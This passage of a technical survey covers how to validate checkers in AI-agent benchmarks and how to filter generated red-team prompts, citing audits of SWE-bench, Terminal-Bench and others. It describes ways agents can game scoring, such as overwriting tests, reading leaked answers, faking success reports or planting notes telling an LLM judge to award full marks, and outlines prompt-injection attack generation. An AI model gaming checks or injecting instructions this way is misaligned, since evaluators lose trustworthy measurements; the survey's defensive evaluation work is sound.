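Zhu and colleagues class this as a failure of task validity. Their checklist has 20 items on outcome validity, 10 on task validity and 13 on reporting results, all listed in the UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*. The outcome items cover the checker, for example whether it handles equivalent answers and whether its tests cover edge cases. The task items cover the setup, for example whether the tools work and whether the agent has no access to the answers. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws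 in task validity.

The split helps a builder find the part that needs repair, but many faults fit both categories. For example, the null agent passes the refusal tasks without having the target skill. This is a task fault, but changing the checker to also require that the agent tell the customer why it refused would remove the fault.

A careless agent can also pass a checker that looks for a sign of success instead of success itself. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack web applications. One attack extracts data by making the database pause and measuring the delay, but the checker only looked for the pause command in the database log. An agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even where it would never run. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw inflated performance by 32.5%.

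The code that reads the test results may also be at fault. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 37 Terminal-Bench tasks and rejected 35 because this code counted skipped tests as passes. On those tasks, an agent could get credit for tests that its own work had caused to be skipped.

### Breaking one requirement

An almost correct solution tests the checker more strictly than an idle agent does. Zhang and colleagues produce such *near-misses* mechanically by removing one step from the reference solution or changing one argument to a neighbouring value. They did this for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench and ran each near-miss in a fresh copy of the environment. On 89 tasks, the checker gave the right verdict on every example. On another 33, it rejected the idle agent but accepted at least one near-miss, catching an average of only 53% of each task's near-misses.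 The other 24 were the refusal tasks.

The same approach works on code. Zhang and colleagues audited 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. In 36 of them, the scoring program gave full marks to the original repair with one block of changes missing.

The filter should also add actions that the customer didn't request, because removing steps and changing values would not expose the fault in the spa checker. If the filter drops the booking call or changes the service, the checker correctly returns 0.0. Neither change produces an extra appointment, so the checker would pass a filter that used only these near-misses.

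A damaged solution can still be correct, so a checker that passes one hasn't necessarily made an error. For Terminal-Bench, Zhang and colleagues made 133 damaged versions of correct results, for example by cutting the solution script short or multiplying a number in an output file by 1.1. The checkers passed 44 of them. On review, 34 of those 44 still met every requirement of the task, often because the cut had removed only a line that printed a message. The other 10 were real checker errors, affecting 6 tasks.

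The examples need testing too. Zhang and colleagues and Yin and colleagues do this with *mutation testing*, which changes or deletes one condition in the checker and runs all the examples again. If no verdict changes, either the examples don't cover that condition or the condition is redundant. For example, deleting the spa checker's condition on the customer's name would change the verdict on a run that books the massage for somebody else. Deleting the condition on the appointment's status would change no verdict, because every new appointment starts as "booked" and the agent has no tool for cancelling one.

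### Other correct solutions

A checker written alongside one solution may accept only that solution. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes this problem from experience reviewing Terminal-Bench tasks. Some submitted tests check whether a particular programming library is installed, although the instruction never asks for it. In one task, the agent had to set file permissions so that only certain people could perform certain operations. One group of tests tried the operations, and another checked the permission settings directly. The second group could fail an agent that had achieved the same result with different settings.

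Bercovich says that tests should check outcomes and leave the method open, and that the instruction should be complete enough that any solution that satisfies it passes the tests. He prefers short instructions, because every added detail is another requirement that the tests might miss. He also recommends checking whether the reference solution relies on facts the agent couldn't know, which it may do if it reaches the answer without investigating.

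For this test, an evaluator has to look for alternative solutions among the failed trial runs, or have someone write a new one from the instruction alone, as Dan and colleagues did when they repaired SWE-Bench Pro. Successful runs can't reveal correct solutions that the checker wrongly fails, because it has already passed them.

Language models that write checkers tend to make them too strict. Yin and colleagues gave 19 models only the instruction and the environment for each of 222 tasks and had them write checkers. The checkers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of right ones. One bank task allowed the agent to look up a customer's past disputes. The checker's list of permitted tools left out this harmless query, so the checker rejected all nine correct solutions.

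Replaying one correct solution against each checker would catch most of these errors. In the records of nine models that Yin and colleagues analysed in more detail, between 87.9% and 96.0% of the wrongful failures came from checkers that failed every solution to their task, right or wrong. Pipelines like Prime Intellect's already run this test, so any overly strict checkers left in their output accept the reference solution but reject other correct ones.

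### What OpenAI's two audits found

SWE-bench Verified shows that human reviewers can miss many over-strict checkers. It contains 500 problems selected from SWE-bench, each reviewed by three engineers before OpenAI released the set in 2024. For each problem, the agent changes the code, and hidden tests from the original fix determine whether it succeeded.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second review, which covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

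In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced a detail of the original repair. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the problem description, so a correct repair that doesn't happen to use it fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that wasn't in the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the original change fixed three bugs, and the tests check all three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

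The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. Tests that reject correct work make models fail, so this selection favours problems with faulty tests. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the full benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. It is probably higher, but the audit didn't examine those problems. The selection would also miss a test so lenient that o3 passed it every time. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has a similar limit by design. It reviews 150 runs that benchmarks scored as failures, so it can't find incorrect work that a checker passed.

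Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimate how many of the full benchmark's 500 problems have over-strict tests. They had two language models check every problem, and both models flagged 23%. On problems with known labels, the pair caught 89% of the over-strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. However, at least 90% of leading agents solve each of those sound problems, and the pair may make more mistakes on harder problems.

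OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports the audit, which covered the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. Agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the full set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and by their judgments 249 were broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

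This figure does apply to all 731 tasks, but it counts any broken task that the filter missed as sound, because nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same detailed review. The categories are also broader than in the February audit, and include misleading instructions and tests so weak that an incomplete repair can pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the investigating agents did so in 4.1%.

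The two audits required at least 828 and 1,430 individual reviews by engineers, more than most builders of generated scenarios could afford.

An over-strict test can also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. A system that had never seen the original repair would probably have failed.

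### Changes of wording and order

A filter can test the scoring program by changing a correct solution in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict. It can swap two independent steps, add a lookup that changes nothing, or reword the final message.

In the spa task, the checker examines only the final appointments, so it doesn't matter if an agent lists the therapists before the services. But the customer's name must match exactly, so an agent that entered "sarah" would fail unless the booking tool capitalized the name.

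Checkers that compare databases tend to do well on this test. None of the 146 tasks in τ²-bench failed a correct solution because of an added harmless call. Checkers that read text do worse. A check for the exact string "63 minutes" would fail "1 hour 3 minutes", and a looser check for "63" anywhere would pass a reply listing every number from 1 to 100.

A filter can measure both errors together by mixing harmless and harmful changes. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) tested a checker for scientific tasks this way. The checker passed 3 of 800 outputs labelled invalid and failed 6 of 400 labelled valid. Two of the three it passed differed from the correct output by a single unit, within the checker's stated tolerance, so their labels may be wrong.

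### Answers within the agent's reach

A checker can judge the final result correctly and still pass an agent that copied the answer. The filter should start the scenario as the agent will see it and search every file the agent can read for the expected answer, the reference solution and the tests. In the spa task, a new tool that printed the whole database would reveal the hidden target fields.

A scoring program can also leave answers in less obvious places. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics processors. The checker ran the correct program first and left the result in the processor's memory, where the agent's program could read it.

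The agent must not be able to change the checker either. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive. The password stopped agents from reading the tests, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could still overwrite them with a test that always succeeds and score 100% without doing any of the work.

According to Bercovich, anything the build instructions copy into a container is generally accessible to the agent, so the tests should be copied in only after the agent has finished. If the task involves part of a larger program, the checker should run the agent's work with a clean copy of the rest. He also suggests telling an agent to cheat and reading what it tries. He used an automated version of this on tasks submitted to Terminal-Bench, which led to an audit of five public benchmarks in which more than 15% of tasks could be passed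 by cheating. This method finds more than a search of the files because it also reveals ways to pass without the answer, such as printing the expected output.

Finding no shortcut doesn't prove that none exists. A more capable agent may find one later.

### How strict a checker should be

Changing a checker so that it stops passing incorrect runs can make it fail correct ones. For example, the spa checker could catch extra bookings by requiring the final database to match the reference solution's. But the reference solution uses therapist T1 and appointment number A1, while Sarah accepts any available massage therapist and the agent can choose the number. The new checker would therefore fail many correct runs.

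A better fix is to require exactly one new appointment, with Sarah's name and the right service, and to allow no other change except to the therapist's availability. The checker's author has to decide what must change, what may vary and what must stay the same. A stored solution specifies only what must change, and only for one way of completing the task.

The same trade-off appears in programming benchmarks. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stronger tests to all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified to catch wrong repairs. Manual inspection found that the new tests for 53 problems required details of the original repair. *SWE-ABS* reports this as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this figure is the share of problems with faulty added tests, not the share of correct repairs those tests would reject. After correction, the stronger tests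 still rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 repairs that had passed the original tests.

Aggarwal and Hu instead had a language model loosen the tests they had flagged as too strict. They then regraded 2,186 failed repairs, and 61% passed. Some of these may be wrong repairs that the looser tests let through. When the model had to loosen tests on problems neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed repairs passed. A loosened checker should therefore go through the near-miss tests again before anyone uses it.

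Sometimes no threshold cleanly separates right from wrong work. Bercovich wrote a task in which the agent trains a model of word meanings, but he was never satisfied with its test. The checker gives the model an analogy to complete, and the answer is "king". In 25 runs of his own, the rank of "king" among the model's suggestions varied from 1 to 40. Requiring a place in the top 10 would fail some sound runs, while accepting the top 75 might pass a poorly trained model.

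Which error does more damage depends partly on the tested system. Suppose a system really completes a share p of the tasks, and the checker passes a share a of right work and a share b of wrong work. The measured score is then

score = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

If a checker passes 85% of correct work and 5% of incorrect work, a weak system that completes 10% of the tasks scores 13%, and about a third of its passes are false. A strong system that completes 90% scores only 77%, almost entirely because the checker fails some of its correct work. Leniency therefore distorts the scores of weak systems most, while strictness mainly distorts the scores of strong ones. A benchmark that seemed accurate when systems did badly can become misleading as they improve, even if nobody changes it. OpenAI's first audit, for example, began after the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to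 80.9% in six months.

### When the checker is a language model

A program can't easily judge whether an explanation is clear or an apology is polite, so some scenarios use a language model as the checker. The model is less likely to reject a correct answer for its unfamiliar wording, but its verdict on the same work may change from one run to the next.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark that relies on a single judging model. Of 500 tasks, 72 got different verdicts on identical input, and in 47 the judge failed a correct answer when the wording changed. So judging with a language model doesn't remove the problem of wording, and every test in this section needs several runs.

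A majority vote helps with random errors. If a judge is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of three verdicts is right about 97% of the time. Voting doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. In a WebArena task about the length of a journey, the correct answer was 63 minutes. The agent answered with 45 minutes of walking and 8 minutes of driving, and the judge accepted it. A program that added the two numbers and compared the total with 63 would have rejected that answer.

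A judge also reads what the agent wrote, and the agent may claim to have cancelled a booking when it hasn't. Zhang and colleagues therefore instruct models that write checkers to base the verdict on the database wherever possible, and to consult the conversation only for what the database can't show. To test this kind of checker, one careless agent should do no work and submit a confident report of success. Another should add a note telling the judge to award full marks.

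Bercovich reports that the Terminal-Bench 3 rules permit a language model as a checker only in rare cases, and only if the task's author can show that it essentially never makes a mistake, for example because several different models always reach the same verdict. Even then, the models may all make the same mistake. The UIUC checklist also calls for measuring the checker's accuracy and its agreement with people, which requires examples that people have graded. Those measurements apply to one version of one model with one set of instructions, so changing the model, its version or its instructions means testing the checker again.

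## Having language models audit the scenario files

Some faults don't show up when a program checks the files or runs the checker on known examples. One is the possible mismatch in the harder spa task between the checker's $195 limit and the $200 in the instruction. A person would notice it by reading the two side by side, and a language model can do this reading too. An *auditor* is a model that compares a scenario's instruction, reference solution, checker and environment and lists where they seem to disagree.

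*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) describes an auditor called BenchGuard. One fault it found was in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks. The task requires an ordered list of drugs with one SMILES string per line. SMILES is a notation for molecular structure, in which ethanol is CCO. But the checker searches the list for the name "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instruction fails. This fault would be hard to catch with a script, because both files are complete and run without error. Finding it requires knowing that "Foscarnet" is a drug's name and not a SMILES string.

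Some of the faults it found can be detected without a language model. In another task, the instruction names the file `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the package contains a file with a different name, and the reference solution loads that one. A simple check that the named files exist would catch the mismatch.

### BenchGuard's six phases

BenchGuard puts all four parts of a task into one prompt, and the model works through six phases in a single call:

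1. It works out from the instruction what the agent must produce.
2. It traces the reference solution line by line and compares its data, method and output with the instruction.
3. It does the same with the checker. In the drug task, the mismatch appears here.
4. It looks for missing, contradictory or impossible requirements in the instruction.
5. It looks for wrong file paths, missing software and limits on resources.
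6. It merges duplicate findings and writes the report. Two findings count as one if a single fix would resolve both.

In the fourth phase, the model must separate details that an agent could discover while working, such as a column name, from choices it could not. In one biology task, the agent must compare gene activity between patients and a control group. The reference solution also adjusts for sex, but the instruction doesn't mention this adjustment. An agent can find the column that records sex, but it has no way to know that the expected answer requires adjusting for it.

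BenchGuard sorts its findings into four categories:

| Category | Typical faults |
| --- | --- |
| Ground truth | the reference solution uses the wrong method, data or output format |
| Evaluation | the checker tests something the instruction didn't ask for, rejects valid answers, or has the wrong tolerance |
| Instruction | essential information is missing, requirements conflict, or the task is impossible as written |
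| Environment | software is missing, paths are wrong, or the task needs resources it doesn't have |

The model also gives each finding a confidence between 0 and 1, and BenchGuard drops those below 0.3. Tu and colleagues warn that these numbers aren't calibrated, so a confidence of 0.8 doesn't mean 80% of such findings are real.

### How many faults BenchGuard finds

Tu and colleagues found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, even though its creators and nine subject specialists had already reviewed the tasks several times. The creators confirmed all 12. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, exactly identified 10 of the defects, and five models together identified 11.

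These figures may overstate *recall*, the share of all defects that an auditor finds, because the list of 12 came from the auditing itself and so excludes any defect that every model missed. If the benchmark contained another 12 such defects, the five models' true recall would be 11 out of 24, but the reported figure would not change.

BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, allows a better test because independent experts re-reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17. Tu and colleagues split the revisions into 24 issues. Between them, the five models exactly matched 20 of these issues (83.3%), or 23 counting partial matches. The best single model matched 13. Running all five models on the 50 tasks cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes.

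Of the 24 issues in the experts' revisions, though, 21 were information missing from the instruction, and the other three were errors in the reference solution or its answer. None was a fault in a checker or an environment, so the 83.3% is little evidence of how well BenchGuard finds such faults. The figure also depends on a language model's judgment of what counts as a match, and the exact matches fell to 19 and 17 when two other models did the judging.

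Using five models also produces more findings to review. Together they reported 383, of which 111 at least partly matched an expert's revision. Another 24 pointed to five distinct, serious inconsistencies. In one, the reference solution drops two samples, although the instruction doesn't include this step. All five models flagged this problem, which the experts had missed. The remaining 248 findings were mostly complaints with no demonstrated effect on scores, objections to defensible scientific choices, and requests for information the agent already had. Sorting through the unmatched findings took under an hour. Keeping only issues that at least three models identified would shorten the list but cut the exact matches from 20 to 11.

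### An audit of 168 benchmarks

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran an auditor on a much larger scale in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026). In their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, one agent downloads a benchmark and records where each task's parts are. A second agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, then uses command-line tools to inspect the files for one task at a time. This costs about 60 cents per task, compared with about 29 cents for BenchGuard's five calls on a BIXBench task.

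The auditor rates an issue's severity by estimating whether most of a hypothetical group of five experienced developers, given only the instruction, could reliably produce work that passes the tests. The issue is minor if they could do so only after some investigation, and major if no amount of expertise would make up for what is missing or wrong. A clear task has no issue, even if it is very hard.

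The auditor flagged a major issue in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks, and at most a minor one in another 15.1%. The rate varied widely by subject:

| Domain | Tasks audited | Flagged with a major issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medical | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |
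| All nine domains | 34,285 | 25.7% |

Some of the auditor's findings rely on knowledge that is not in the files. A question in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, asks what kind of building an artwork was made for, and the answer key gives a royal palace. The auditor identified the picture as Fra Angelico's *Annunciation*, painted for a convent in Florence. "Religious institution" was one of the other options, so a model that recognised the painting and chose that option would be marked wrong. A human reviewer agreed with the finding.

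Seven of the 22 safety and alignment benchmarks account for about three quarters of the domain's flagged tasks, so the overall rate of 42.2% doesn't describe a typical benchmark. The auditor flagged 115 of 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench, but only 6 of 200 in SAGE-Eval. A rate near 100% suggests either a fault that all the tasks share or a misreading that the auditor repeated on each one.

### Why the flagged share is not a defect rate

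People reviewed 56 of the major findings (an appendix gives the number as 54). They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. With a sample this size, the true rate of full agreement could plausibly be from about 60% to 83%.

To measure recall, Wang and colleagues compared the auditor's findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had made independently. The repairs addressed 21 issues that could affect an agent. The auditor exactly identified 14 of them (66.7%), or 17 counting partial matches. It also found issues that the maintainers had missed. It flagged 11 tasks outside their repairs, and when people checked its 11 findings on the seven most serious of these tasks, they fully agreed with eight.

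If precision and recall were known for the whole collection, they would give an estimate of the true rate:

share of defective tasks = flagged share × precision ÷ recall.

With the figures above, this is 25.7% × 0.73 ÷ 0.667, or about 28%. The result is close to the flagged share only because the two corrections nearly cancel. The inputs also aren't really compatible. The 25.7% comes from an auditor that read only files, while the recall comes from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, that also read recorded runs. The precision is a share of findings, not of tasks, and a task can have several findings.

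The reviewed findings also came from 12 prominent benchmarks, none of them in the safety or medical domains, so the true defect rate for safety tasks could be far from 42.2%. If precision on safety tasks were 50% and recall 90%, about 23% of the tasks would be defective. If precision were 90% and recall 50%, about 76% would be defective.

On SWE-bench Pro, the auditor read only the files and flagged major issues in 85 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI's researcher later judged 200 of the same tasks to be broken, so the auditor's major flags covered at most 43% of those. The comparison is rough, because some tasks with only minor flags may also have met OpenAI's standard for a broken task.

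### Reading files or reading runs

Auto Benchmark Audit can also read recordings of agents attempting a task, along with the test results. Wang and colleagues compared audits with and without this extra evidence on eight benchmarks, and the auditor flagged major issues in 8.5% more of the tasks on average when it had the evidence. Some faults, such as an environment that has changed since the benchmark's release, appear only in a run, while others, such as ambiguous metadata, are mainly visible in the files.

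On average, the file-based audit gave a major rating to 53% of the issues that the run-based audit rated as major, with a range of 29% to 63% across benchmarks. Wang and colleagues see this overlap as support for reading files alone, but the file-based audit still missed nearly half of the major issues that the run-based audit found. The percentage also depends on which audit is the baseline. If one audit flags 20 tasks and the other flags only 10 of those 20, the agreement is 50% with the first audit as the baseline and 100% with the second.

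The overlap was smaller in the repair of SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues flagged 54 tasks from failed runs, and their file audit had caught only 15 of them. An earlier round of repairs had presumably already removed the more obvious faults.

More evidence doesn't always help an auditor. When Tu and colleagues added the full program that an agent had written for each ScienceAgentBench task, GPT-5.4's exact matches rose from 7 to 10 out of 12. When they added only summaries of the runs on BIXBench, Gemini 3.0 Flash's matches rose from 11 to 16 out of 24, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 13 to 8. A filter that has already made trial runs should therefore give the auditor the complete recordings, and probably keep the findings from the files as well.

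### What happens to scores without the flagged tasks

Wang and colleagues also recalculated published scores after removing the tasks that the run-based audit had flagged. Without the tasks that had major or minor issues, average scores rose by almost 10 percentage points on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2. The top system's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% to 90.8%, or to 84.1% if only the tasks with major issues were removed. The top three systems kept their places, but one lower-ranked system rose eight places and another fell eight.

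A higher score after removing flagged tasks doesn't show that those tasks were broken. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks. Removing 10 tasks at random would leave its score at about 80%, but removing 10 that it failed would raise the score to 89%, even if all 10 were sound. An auditor that reads the agent's runs can see which tasks the agent failed, so it may simply be finding reasons to flag those tasks.

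Wang and colleagues tested this objection by sorting the tasks according to whether the agent had passed and whether the auditor had flagged a major issue. On most of the benchmarks, the run-based audit also flagged a fair number of tasks that the agent had passed, often as many as the file-based audit or more. If the auditor were only following failures, its extra flags should have fallen on failed tasks.

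This rules out the extreme version of the objection, but seeing a failure could still make the auditor more likely to flag a task. A stronger test would give the auditor the same recordings with the results hidden, or compare how often people agree with its findings on passed and failed tasks. The best evidence that the run-based findings are real comes from SWE-bench Verified, where people reviewed 25 major findings by hand and fully agreed with 92% of them.

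Repairing a task is more informative than removing it, because the agent then gets a fair attempt at it. After ScienceAgentBench repaired tasks that BenchGuard had flagged, most of the reported scores rose slightly. One small model's success rate went from 6.5% to 8.2%. In another setting, the score fell from 43.1% to 41.2%, so the old version had probably given credit for some wrong work.

### Making auditors prove their findings

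Later auditors have to support their claims with more than an argument. Zhang and colleagues had a model audit the checkers for 82 tasks in the agent benchmark Agents' Last Exam, and it reported 723 suspected faults. A second model received each finding with the checker's source code and tried to disprove it, rejecting all but the 158 findings it had no doubt about.

Most of the rejected findings described intended behaviour or exaggerated the severity of a problem. Only 4% were based on misread code or invented numbers. The refuter may have rejected some real faults, because its rule is to reject a finding when in doubt.

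The last step was to run a counterexample. For one data-processing task, the checker compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to. It gave full marks to a result that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". Zhang and colleagues ran counterexamples for 70 findings, with these results:

| Result | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Confirmed | 36 |
| Disproved | 2 |
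| Inconclusive, because the reference solution didn't get full marks | 31 |
| Failed to run | 1 |

Of the findings that a run could confirm or rule out, 95% were real. The defect rate depends heavily on the standard of proof. Confirmed faults affect 27 of the 82 tasks, but including findings that the refuter did not reject and that had no successful test would raise this to 62.

*TestJack* (2026) applies a similar rule to runs that passed. Its auditor examines one passing run at a time and must back every claim with evidence, such as a failing example, a test-coverage report or the exact lines of code. The auditor also writes new tests, and another model decides which to keep. Auditing passing runs avoids the bias towards failed tasks and is suited to finding checkers that accept wrong work.

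An auditor can still miss faults in a part it doesn't examine. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examines whether tools do what they report. According to the paper, the earlier audits it surveyed had looked at task files, environment settings, checkers and judges. In one benchmark, a tool tells the agent that it has written the requested data, but no code performs the write, and the benchmark's checker accepts the tool's message as proof. A filter can catch this kind of fault without a language model by calling each tool and checking whether the data changed.

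Experience with SWE-Bench Pro also suggests keeping expectations modest. Engineers reviewed every flag from Dan and colleagues' two audits and rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 flagged tasks. Claims that the instruction revealed the solution were the most likely to be wrong. In the released version, the main repair to 119 tasks was to state a requirement that the tests already enforced. Only 25 of these repairs came from confirmed flags, and the other 94 came from a final review of the whole set. Some of the 94 may be harmless clarifications, but the auditors probably missed many real gaps.

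### Auditors from the generator's own family

If one model writes a scenario and a closely related model audits it, both may make the same mistake. An auditor from any model family could still catch a wrong service identifier in the spa task by looking it up in the database. But if the generator omits a step as too obvious to state, a related auditor may assume the same step and fail to flag the omission.

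How often this happens is an open question. Tu and colleagues compared auditors from three companies, but not on scenarios that those companies' models had written. Their results show that models differ in what they flag. On BIXBench, only GPT-5.4 reported judges biased towards one way of solving a task. The two Claude models reported 30 cases of checkers that ignored randomness, compared with 6 from GPT-5.4 and none from the two Gemini models. These are counts of findings, not confirmed faults, so the differences could reflect how readily each model reports a problem as well as which problems it misses.

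Using at least one auditor from another family therefore seems sensible, and it costs only a few cents more per scenario. An evaluator can also measure the problem by planting the same known faults in sound scenarios and comparing how many each auditor finds. Zhang and colleagues tried this on just two checkers, one correct and one with a planted fault. Their auditor found the fault and reported nothing on the correct checker, but two checkers are far too few to estimate an error rate. Planted faults may also be easier to find than a generator's own mistakes, particularly mistakes that come from an assumption the auditor shares.

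## Filtering generated red-team prompts

A system can pass a red-team prompt by refusing it, even if the prompt is broken, so a pass is little evidence that the prompt is valid. The filter therefore has to check what the prompt asks for and what would happen if a system complied. A valid prompt meets six conditions.

| Condition | Example of a fault | Usual filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is coherent | the text breaks off before the request | rules on length and language, then a judging model |
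| It asks for the behaviour under test | a privacy test asks about malware | a judging model that compares the prompt with the risk |
| A full answer would be harmful | the answer is ordinary household advice | a trained classifier, or a judgment of a real answer |
| It keeps its intent after rewriting | a request for someone's address becomes a question about privacy law | comparison with the original request |
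| It differs from the other prompts | the same request comes from a new fictional character | text similarity |
| It uses only channels the attacker controls | the planted text sits in a file that only the user can edit | a fixed place for the attack, plus rules |

### Coherence, relevance and harm

Coherence is the easiest condition to check, but a strict filter can reject valid prompts because some real attacks deliberately use encoded text. In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that turns named risks, such as hate speech, into test prompts. They left encoded attacks out of this part of their work to keep the finished prompts readable and reusable. Their relevance checker compares each modified prompt with the original risk, and the generator replaces any prompt that has drifted too far from it.

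It is much harder to tell whether a prompt would be harmful if answered. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) generated a set of 820 prompts called AutoRed-Hard and asked eight models whether each might lead to an unsafe response. GPT-4o flagged 70%, while DeepSeek's model flagged 8%. Llama Guard 2, a classifier trained to detect unsafe content, flagged 18%.

The low figures could mean that the prompts hide their intent well, as Diao and colleagues conclude, or that many of the prompts are harmless. In one example from the companion set, AutoRed-Medium, a dog owner asks for home remedies to replace antibiotics, and the model's suggestions include honey and a visit to the vet. A classifier given only the prompt can't reliably distinguish a subtly harmful request from a harmless one.

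A more direct way to filter prompts is to judge an answer to each one. A model without safety training can answer the prompt as fully as possible, and a person can decide whether that answer would do harm. If it wouldn't, no tested system could fail on that prompt.

The answer to a red-team prompt also has to give the user something new. GPT-Red, an OpenAI model that attacks other models, has a filter that rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). A system that complied would produce alarming text, but the user would have supplied its content. A second filter rejects prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user.

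### Rewritten and repeated prompts

Generators often rewrite a prompt that models refuse, and the new version may ask for something else. In one of AutoRed's examples, a government official first asks about controversial ways to secure energy resources. In the rewritten prompt, which scores higher as an attack, the official instead asks about lightly regulated energy investments with high returns.

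A filter can catch rewritten prompts that no longer make the original harmful request by keeping that request and judging every response against it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines success this way, so the judge receives both the response and the original request. If the rewritten prompt asks for something harmless, the attack fails. The evaluator should still remove the prompt, because otherwise its failure counts as resistance by the tested system.

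To measure variety, Diao and colleagues convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculate 1 minus the average similarity between pairs. AutoRed-Hard scores 0.83, while CodeChameleon, a template-based attack method, scores 0.29.

An average like this is useful for comparing whole sets but poor for finding duplicates. If every prompt in a set of 1,000 had one exact copy, only 500 of the 499,500 pairs would be identical, and the average would hardly change. Comparing each prompt with its nearest neighbour would find the copies. The filter should also compare the original requests, since two prompts can put the same request in very different stories.

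### What the attacker controls

GPT-Red specialises in *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. A model that earns rewards for successful attacks has a reason to cheat, for example by rewriting parts of the agent's run that no outsider could touch. OpenAI's July 2026 paper therefore makes validity a condition of the reward:

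1. The training program picks a place for the attack, usually one tool response or a few unprivileged files. The attacker can't edit privileged files, such as the user's standing instructions to the agent.
2. The attacker tries out drafts on the target model and submits a final version.
3. Programs and language models check the submission. They may require it to match the tool's normal output format or stay under a length limit.
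4. An invalid attack earns zero. A valid one goes into the chosen place, and the agent's run continues from there.

When the attacker replaces an image, the new image must also keep the facts needed for the user's task. Otherwise the agent could fail the task because that information is missing.

The approach relies heavily on the fixed place, which a program can enforce exactly. The language-model checks are less certain. Wallace and colleagues call the whole approach highly effective, but their assessment was qualitative and gives no false-accept or false-reject rate.

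The permitted channels depend on the attacker that the test assumes. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generates attacks on assistants such as OpenClaw, and some of its scenarios start with malicious text already in the agent's instruction file. GPT-Red's rules would forbid this, but AutoRedClaw allows it because a separate group of scenarios tests whether outside content can get the agent to write such text into its own files. A high failure rate in the scenarios that start with a compromised file shows that the agent often fails once the file is compromised, but not how likely the compromise is.

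### AutoRed's verifier

Testing every candidate prompt on several models is slow, so AutoRed trains a classifier, the *verifier*, to predict the result. The language model Mistral Large wrote two million prompts, each from the viewpoint of an invented person, and 50,000 of these were run on six fairly small models. Each prompt's score, from 0 to 6, is the number of models whose response Llama Guard 2 judged unsafe. Diao and colleagues then trained the verifier, a small language model, to predict this score from the prompt alone. Prompts with a predicted score of 6 became AutoRed-Hard, and the 6,342 with a predicted score of 5 became AutoRed-Medium.

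On 2,000 test prompts, the verifier's precision was 0.68, meaning that 68% of the prompts it scored above 3 had drawn unsafe responses from more than three models. Diao and colleagues don't report recall.

They also don't report a run of the pipeline without the verifier, which would isolate its effect, but two of their other experiments allow a rough estimate. One shows how many of 100,000 new prompts received each verifier score, and the other gives the success rate against GPT-4o at each score. Multiplying the two numbers for each score gives the last column.

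| Verifier's score | Prompts | Success against GPT-4o | Expected successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 88,564 | 0.6% | 531 |
| 1 | 10,102 | 4.7% | 478 |
| 2 to 4 | 961 | 42% | 404 |
| 5 | 331 | 78% | 257 |
| 6 | 42 | 82% | 34 |

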